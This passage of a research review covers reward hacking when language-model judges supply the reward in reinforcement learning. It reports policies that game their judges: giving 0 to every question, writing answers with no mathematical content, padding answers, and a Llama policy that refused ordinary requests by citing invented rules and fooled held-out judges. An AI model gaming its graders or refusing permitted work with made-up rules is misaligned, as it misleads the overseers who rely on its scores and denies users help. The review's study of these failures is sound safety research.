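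*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a related problem with a judge that had no source text to check against. The judge flagged errors in 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and in 54% when it also saw the question, apparently because the question led it to form its own belief about the answer.

### Weak judges and judges that keep changing

Committing to an answer helps only if the judge can usually solve the task. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge selected one, and hidden tests checked whether it worked.

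When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, its pass rate for the selected programs exceeded their success on the tests by 0.59. Having the judge commit to a solution first increased this gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the same step reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. The judge sketched a solution and then graded the program, rather than checking whether the two matched, because two correct programs can look completely different. The bound derived above therefore does not apply.

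The judge's own answers also stop being a reliable check when the judge is the policy being trained. In majority-vote training, a policy answers each problem several times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. On one set of competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answer keys. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the policy learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

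*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from science questions. A Qwen2.5-3B policy worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to every question, so all its attempts agreed and earned the full reward. In this set-up the answer key contains the policy's own errors, so the independence assumption fails completely. A judge with fixed weights would not change its answers to match the policy's.

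Majority voting works at first even though many of its answer keys are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. A wrong key pushes the policy towards a mistake specific to one problem, and in a large batch these pushes mostly cancel out. If a share ε of right-or-wrong rewards is flipped at random, the expected update is

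(1 − 2ε) × the update from correct rewards

Flipping 30% of the rewards at random shrinks the update to 40% of its size but keeps its direction. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share by penalizing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update did not keep its original direction.

This suggests another advantage of judging by one's own answer. A blind judge's mistakes depend on the problem, so many of them may cancel out, whereas a judge that responds to plausible wording can make the same kind of mistake on every problem, and those mistakes add up. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model, which favors certain kinds of response across problems, gave less accurate updates than majority voting, though they did not test Zhou's judges.

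### Does independence matter more than family?

The best evidence comes from Zhou's repetition of the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. The other two runs showed no hacking, so training a model on its own verdicts does not always lead to hacking within two rounds.

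Zhou then had Qwen3-4B grade the Gemma policy's answers from two of the hacked runs. When it graded them in the ordinary way, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers, up from 35% before training. When it solved the problems itself before seeing the policy's answers, it accepted 0.5% and 1.0%. The judge came from a different family than the policy in both cases, but that alone did not keep it from accepting wrong answers.

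Some of the improvement may come from additional reasoning, because the Qwen judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) when solving a problem, while ordinary verdicts had a limit of 256.

Judges from other families have an advantage when no policy is training against them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together. Judges from another family generally improved accuracy most, and models judging their own answers improved it least. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the policy's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

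These results concern answers that nobody optimized to pass the judge, so they do not conflict with Zhou's. A judge from a different family can filter ordinary answers well and still offer little protection during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a Qwen policy's accuracy peaked and then declined whether the judge was Gemma or SmolLM.

A judge from a different family doesn't always do better on ordinary answers either. Before any optimization, Zhou's Gemma judge accepted 60% of the Qwen policy's wrong programs, while the larger Qwen3-8B, from the policy's own family, accepted 26%. The judge's ability to do the task may have mattered more than its family.

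For problems with short answers that the judge can solve, independence from the policy's answer seems to matter more than a difference in family. The bound is still only useful if the policy's and judge's errors do not overlap too much. Zhou's training experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, focused mainly on grade-school maths, and usually ran two rounds of DPO and never more than five. They do not show how well the method would withstand longer training or more capable policies.

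Requiring an exact match is a more basic limit, because an essay or a piece of advice has no single correct answer for a judge to write down first. One alternative is debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge decides. Google DeepMind's alignment team reports in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that training with debate can reduce reward hacking when a language model supplies the reward.

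## Judges of different families and sizes used as the reward

Zhou's Llama judge looked harder to exploit than the Qwen judge but was also stricter before training began. Wang's experiments on grade-school maths allow a fairer comparison because they measure how far each judge deteriorates from its own starting point. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of test problems at the start. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from Qwen, Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

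Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four training runs for each. Every run used GRPO to train the policy on a single judge's scores.

### Measuring how badly a policy fools its judge

For each combination, Wang chose an acceptance threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. Judges still differed in how many wrong answers they accepted at that threshold, so the main measure takes the starting rate into account:

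fooled fraction = (false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later. Its fooled fraction was therefore (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37, meaning it now accepted 37% of the wrong answers it would have rejected before. A judge with a fooled fraction of 1 accepts every wrong answer.

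The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. The onset is the step at which the fraction first reaches 0.3 for two five-step windows in a row.

Wang also measured each judge's AUC before training, which is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). Wang calculated it from the policy's own answers, so it already reflects any blind spots that the judge shares with the policy, which lower the AUC.

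### The policy's own family supplied the best judge

The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Onset (step) | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
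| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |

Among the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen policy fooled the Qwen judge least. The plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, each based on four runs. This result runs against the usual advice to use a judge from a different family than the policy.

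The advantage was less clear among smaller judges. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama judges had almost the same plateau, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.14. But the Llama judge's fooled fraction kept rising after step 150. With the larger policy, the plateaus were 0.65 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama.

### Family or accuracy?

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was also the best at telling this policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Over all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC generally had a lower plateau. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the combinations as independent, when many share a judge or a policy.

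All of Wang's policies were Qwen models, so the results can't show whether the Qwen judge did well because it was related to the policy. Testing this would require training policies from other families too. If a Llama policy also fooled the Qwen judge less than it fooled the other judges, the relationship would not be the reason. The judges' families also differ in training data, release date and chat template. Qwen models may be better at this kind of maths, but Wang recorded how well a judge could solve the problems for only two of the judges.

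Comparing judges with similar AUCs removes part of this difficulty:

| Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Llama judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B: AUC 0.844, plateau 0.82 | 8B: AUC 0.842, plateau 0.67 | OLMo 7B: AUC 0.829, plateau 0.85 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B: AUC 0.740, plateau 0.98 | 3B: AUC 0.762, plateau 0.83 | OLMo 1B: AUC 0.759, plateau 0.99 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B: AUC 0.677, plateau 0.97 | 3B: AUC 0.697, plateau 0.80 | Qwen3 0.6B: AUC 0.702, plateau 0.98 |

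At similar AUCs, the Llama judges had plateaus about 0.15 lower than the Qwen2.5 judges, but the OLMo judges, which are also from another family, did no better than the Qwen2.5 ones. The Llama result therefore seems more likely to come from something particular to Llama than from difference from the policy in general. The groups of runs are small, and for the middle row the 95% interval for the difference between Llama and Qwen2.5 only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.27).

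Another possibility is that hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang planned two comparisons to test this, and both results were the opposite of what this explanation predicts. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy, and a 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size of its own. The policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached the onset 2.6 times sooner, and its plateau was 0.40 higher. Over all 12 combinations, the plateau's correlation with the ability gap was only −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34), but there were too few combinations to separate the two explanations formally.

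### No judge clearly improved the policy

A judge that is hard to fool might still fail to improve the policy's accuracy. The largest average gain in test accuracy with any judge was 3.7 percentage points, which is within the noise of a 200-question test. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' scores were evidently a worse training signal for that policy than the answer key. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy may be due more to the short training than to the judges.

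Training accuracy, measured on randomly sampled answers, overstated how much the smaller policy had learned. After 50 steps with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of its sampled answers had risen by 14.7 points, but the accuracy of its single most likely answers had risen by only 2.6 points (−2.3 to 7.5). The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favored.

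### Partial transfer to a Llama judge

Ordinary errors fooled the judges. In a sample of 220 answers that the judges accepted but the automatic check marked wrong, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips were no more common with weak judges than with strong ones. If policies learn general mistakes like these, other judges might accept them too.

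Wang tested this by giving a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers from runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled it. The fooled fractions were 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other, where a negative value means the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than the policy's wrong answers from before training. Answers from runs with the two larger Qwen2.5 judges gave fractions of 0.07 to 0.36, but some of these values are inflated because the automatic check misread some correct answers as wrong.

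On the same scale, Zhou's re-scoring test gives a fooled fraction of 0.17 for the Llama judge and 0.67 for the Gemma judge. Exploits therefore transfer much better to some judges outside the policy's family than to others.

When the same Llama judge supplied the reward in Wang's experiments, its fooled fraction reached 0.80 to 0.83. Differing from the policy helped the judge reject mistakes the policy had learned from Qwen judges, but gave it little protection once the policy trained against it directly.

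### Judges of strangers' answers

Lu and colleagues found that judges filter answers from other families best, which seems to conflict with Wang's result. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct and a judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 54 of every 66 accepted answers are correct, and the gain is about 22 points. If it instead accepts 50% of the wrong answers, 54 of every 74 accepted answers are correct, and the gain is about 13 points.

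Lu and colleagues compared how well the same judge evaluated its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. Wang compared different judges of the same policy. Both results can hold at once, because a strong judge may be worse at judging answers from its own family than from other families and still be the best judge available for a policy in its family.

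Verifier gain also has a ceiling. If a model solves 90% of problems, no judge can add more than 10 points, and the model's few mistakes are probably on problems that it would also find hard to judge. This puts strong models at a disadvantage when they judge themselves. But the ceiling cannot easily explain why judges accepted more wrong answers from models that solved problems in a similar way to them, even when the judge and model were from different families.

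A same-family judge might also do less well with current models than in Wang's experiments, where the policies and nearly all of the Qwen judges belonged to an older generation. Training Qwen models to reason made them better at judging other families' answers but worse at judging their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way have already corrected the mistakes they can find. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their work in 96% of solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

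### Judges with a reference solution

In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's family in a complete training run and found little effect. Their policy was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about text, images and video. They first fine-tuned it to write compact reasoning, then trained it for 200 steps with GRPO. The judge compared each solution with a verified step-by-step reference and counted matching steps, unsupported steps and useful extra steps.

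| Judge | Policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% |

Replacing the largest Qwen judge with Gemini or GPT-5.5 changed the result by 0.3 points either way. Using the smallest Qwen judge lowered it by 3.7 points. A reward for only the format and final answer gave 64.5%, so grading the steps with the smallest judge was worse than not grading them.

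The answer key limits what this experiment can show about hacking, because a correct final answer earned 0.9 out of a maximum reward of about 1.4, and that part depended little on the judge. Wang's judges, by contrast, had to assess whether a solution was right without a reference.

Xu and colleagues also had Gemini and GPT-5.5 re-score solutions from the run with the largest Qwen judge. Both models' scores correlated with Qwen's at about 0.94 throughout training. Over the 200 steps, the average reward rose by 0.32 under Qwen's scoring and by 0.27 under each of the other two. About 15% of the improvement Qwen measured was therefore specific to Qwen. The policy may have mildly exploited the Qwen judge, or the judges may use the top of the scale differently.

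### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give a reason for caution about choosing the judge that scores best on a test set, as Wang's correlation might suggest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on maths problems with an answer key. A rule-based check compared each answer with the key. Such rules can miss correct answers in an unexpected format, and in tests on four datasets they missed 14% of correct answers on average. A small language model, the verifier, therefore rechecked every answer the rules rejected.

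With an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the policy averaged 57.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned that verifier to grade better. On a fixed test set, the tuned verifier accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

The policy exploited the improved verifier during training. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while the policy's answers got worse, as judged by GPT-4o, the gold evaluator. The policy had learned to write answers with no mathematical content. Its best average accuracy was 55.6%, so about three quarters of the benefit of adding a verifier had disappeared. Both verifiers came from the same checkpoint, which rules out family and size as the cause.

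Another verifier, xVerify-3B, was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier on the fixed test and was also robust in training, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning before the judge reaches a verdict.

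Huang and colleagues' results do not contradict Wang's correlation. Wang's judges accepted ordinary mistakes, which were already common in the answers used to calculate AUC. Huang's policy found a kind of answer that rarely appears in an ordinary test set, so accuracy on that set could not have revealed the weakness.

### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A judge may have many weaknesses that a particular policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates:

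exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the exploit × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, an exploit that appears in 2% of responses and succeeds 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that succeeds 90% of the time but appears in 0.3% of responses is rewarded about 0.7 times.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, seven judges and 14 known types of empty or manipulative answer. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the type that had the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified this type in six of those runs, and the policy's habits alone in two. Judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers tended to be the ones exploited.

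These runs included two verifiers that Huang and colleagues had compared, one fine-tuned and one untuned, both from the same checkpoint. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untuned one in one run, although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%).

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In GRPO, a reward counts for more when fewer responses in the group earn one. On the hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses, and a successful exploit received a training signal of about 1.9. On the easy problems, they accepted about 64%, and the signal was about 0.7.

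Lyu and colleagues had to plant the exploits in the examples used to fine-tune the policy beforehand. The original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and it never exploited the judge in three control runs without planting. In the main runs, exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The prediction also held in six further runs that planted only two exploits each, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The study therefore shows which available exploit comes to dominate, but provides less evidence about how a policy first comes to write one.

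The case for a different judge also depends on how often the policy makes each mistake. Suppose a policy makes mistake A in 8% of its answers and mistake B in 2% (invented numbers). One judge accepts half of the A mistakes and a tenth of the B mistakes, while another does the reverse. The two judges look equally lenient on a test with equal numbers of A and B mistakes. But the first rewards a mistake in 4.2% of the policy's answers, and the second in only 1.8%. A judge from the policy's own family might be more like the first, because it would rate the same mistakes as plausible.

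Wang measured the judges' starting false-positive rates on the policy's own mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of these mistakes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 28% and the OLMo judge 27%. Any tendency of the Qwen judge to share the policy's mistakes was too small to outweigh its greater accuracy.

A judge's family is also a poor guide to its specific weaknesses. When Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026, one accepted one type of empty answer on 85% of problems, while the other accepted none of the 14 types on more than 1.5%.

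### Shared errors in safety judges

Most of this evidence comes from maths, but *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that decide whether a response is harmful. Jev, a commercial judge, confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, safety judges from two other developers, also passed 15 and 16 of those 30, respectively. If the errors had been independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have passed about three.

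Whether these shared errors led to exploitation depended partly on the form of the reward. Lee and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen policies on the probability of harm that Jev reported. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed, as measured by their main reference judge, fell in all 11 runs. When they reduced Jev's output to pass or fail, this amount rose in both runs with a Llama policy.

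### Weakening the judge and adding an opponent

Comparisons between judges usually change more than one variable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a test that kept the judge's weights fixed and changed only its ability to reason. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker member of the same family. The task was competition maths problems, and the judge had no answer key.

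With the normal judge, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy hacked it faster. The judge's family and weights had not changed, so the loss of reasoning must have been responsible.

The team's main remedy was to add a critic. The policy, acting as "Alice", wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as "Bob", argued that it was wrong. The judge read both before deciding. If Alice's reward was r, Bob's was 1 − r, and training improved both roles at once. Alice's accuracy reached a higher peak of 74.7% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

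With the weakened judge, a single critique gave less protection. Letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy almost to the level it had reached with one critique and the normal judge.

The critic was the policy itself, so the benefit did not come from another model family. In preliminary tests, separate critics with fixed weights did no better than no critic. Apparently the critic has to keep adapting as the policy finds new ways to persuade the judge. The team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

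Debate training is slower, and the critic, Bob, can also hack the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, Bob won nearly every debate with long, emphatic critiques, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

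## Held-out judges that check a policy during training

If strong optimization eventually leads a policy to exploit the flaws in any fixed judge, a developer needs to know when this has begun. One way to check is to score the policy at intervals with a different, held-out judge. Because this judge's scores never enter the reward, training cannot directly reinforce answers that exploit its mistakes.

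The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where researchers test a model on data it has not trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers applied it to human feedback by splitting their preference data in half and training separate reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against a reward model from one half and scored them with reward models from the other. The scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out score was lower. The researchers considered these experiments inconclusive because the reward models may fail in the same ways.

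Many researchers now take the held-out judge from another model family. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 policy to care for simulated dementia patients, with a larger Qwen3.5 model as the judge. For their main results, they used scores from Claude Opus 4.7 to rule out a preference for Qwen's style. Such a final score guards against bias, but detecting exploitation requires comparing both judges' scores throughout training.

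### Why a widening gap is the warning sign

Two judges rarely use a scale in the same way, so a difference between their scores means little by itself. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus that judge's error. Subtracting one score from the other removes the quality:

gap = training judge's error − held-out judge's error

If one judge is simply more lenient, the gap stays the same throughout training. If it widens, the training judge's error is growing faster than the held-out judge's. An example with invented numbers:

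| | True quality | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Later, if only the training judge is fooled | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Later, if both judges are fooled equally | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

In the last row, the policy has become worse, but the held-out score has risen and the gap has not changed. As with a panel, comparing the two judges' scores does not expose an error that both share.

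Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore ignore the size of the gap and look at the direction of the two judges' score curves. A fixed bias in either judge cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, but they acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy could. For example, a held-out judge that is too hard on long answers may give lower scores as a policy's answers grow longer, even if the answers are improving.

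In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a held-out reward model exposed a flaw in a reward model for harmlessness. The harmlessness model gave high scores to policies that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the held-out model gave the same refusals low scores.

### A weak grader and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used held-out judges to track hacking in medicine and science, where many questions have no single correct answer. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that those criteria carried. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO.

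The study compared two judges as the source of the reward, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics as a check, and its grades were not used as reward.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel judges rejected it:

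exploitation rate = weight of wrong new credits / weight of all new credits

If the training judge begins to credit 50 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 20 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit does not count as wrong if only two panel judges reject the criterion.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
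|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in exploitation. If wrong credits stay at 20 but genuine ones fall from 30 to 10, the rate rises from 40% to 67% because real progress has slowed. The reward curves help distinguish this from a real increase in exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its own scores kept rising in both domains. In medicine, the panel's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy for a while, but the later rewards were mostly for exploiting the judge.

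Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria. The medical policy started at 0.214. With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

Using more capable policies did not prevent the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

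### Strength, not family

Both training judges came from a different family than the Qwen policy, so that difference cannot explain why GPT-OSS-120B resisted reward hacking so much better than the other judge. Its greater accuracy is the more likely reason. No run used a judge from the policy's own family. The researchers considered Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it was the most lenient candidate, wrongly crediting 37% of all medical criteria, and they did not train with it.

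The panel was not fully independent of the training judges, because GPT-5.4 also comes from OpenAI. Credit from a training judge counts as wrong only if all three panel judges reject it, so a mistake goes uncounted if even one of them shares it. If GPT-5.4 shares more of GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes than GPT-4o-mini's, the exploitation rate makes the strong judge look better than it was. The HealthBench results don't settle this, because the grader there was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

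A separate comparison with human experts supports the ranking of the two judges. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both domains, about the same as the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A gap of four to six points on a fixed test was associated with a very large difference during training, although each configuration was run only once.

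The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted related content that wasn't what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three causes was nearly the same for both models.

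This suggests that a stronger judge has the same kinds of weakness but is harder to exploit. However, the categories are broad, and two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different answers. Both judges also come from the same developer, so a judge from another developer might have a different mix of weaknesses.

### An error in the rubric

The panel and the training judges used the same rubrics, so the panel could not detect what the rubrics left out. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubrics. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when it did not.

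| Quality (scale of 1 to 7) | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and its answers almost tripled in length. The strong judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, by a slightly different calculation.

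The verdict without rubrics isn't neutral either, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and mark down padding, which works against long answers. The same comparison was much closer on HealthBench questions, where the untrained model won about 57% of the decided cases. No physician compared the answers, so it is unclear which verdict doctors would agree with.

Using a held-out judge from a different model family therefore tests only part of the evaluation. If both judges use the same criteria, they share any errors in those criteria, however different the models are.

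### Fooling judges that never supplied the reward

A policy can also learn to fool a held-out judge without training on its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on general instructions. The training judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored answers from 0 to 9. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong training judge. It also labeled the data used to teach the training judges to score.

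Some training judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. With the score-only judges, all three policies ended up hacking severely. Their training scores approached the maximum while the gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed this and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

These runs include policies and judges from the same family and from different families. The Llama policy hacked its Qwen judge just as the two Qwen policies hacked theirs, so the difference in family gave it no protection. The three policies differ in more than family, so small differences between their results would be hard to interpret.

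With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it refused ordinary requests by citing invented rules, then added assurances that the refusal was correct. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even though its instructions warned against text written to win a high score, and several further changes to the instructions did not help. Someone reading the two curves in the usual way would have concluded that training had gone very well.

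The training judges' accuracy gave no warning. Agreement below is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test | Did falling gold scores reveal the hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, not taught with it | 85.1 | Yes |

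The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge about equally often. The one trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning probably also picked up its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool that judge could also fool the gold judge. In that case the gold judge was not really held out, because its reasoning had shaped the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that judges with similar accuracy before training held up differently during it, and gives some evidence that judges share weaknesses.

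The Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in its training, and imitation cannot explain this. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The benchmark used different questions and instructions from those in training, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult questions.

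The Qwen policies did not reach this level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. The most effective deception in this study therefore came from a policy and a training judge of different families, but this may have been chance, since the comparison included only one Llama model.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so these results do not show that a judge from another developer would have been fooled as badly. In Zhou and Wang's maths experiments, how well exploits transferred depended on the judge.

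The result also makes the stable exploitation rates with GPT-OSS-120B less reassuring. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for fewer than 500 steps, whereas the Llama policy needed at least 700 to learn to fool the same model. The step counts are not directly comparable because the two studies used different learning rates and tasks, but a judge whose exploitation rate stays stable for several hundred steps may still have a weakness that the policy has not yet found.

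### Dropping criteria or stopping early

Once a held-out judge reveals hacking, a developer can stop training or change the reward. Yang and colleagues tried changing the reward. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' answers to new questions with different criteria. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training answer.

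Without any countermeasure, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers on the hardest part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

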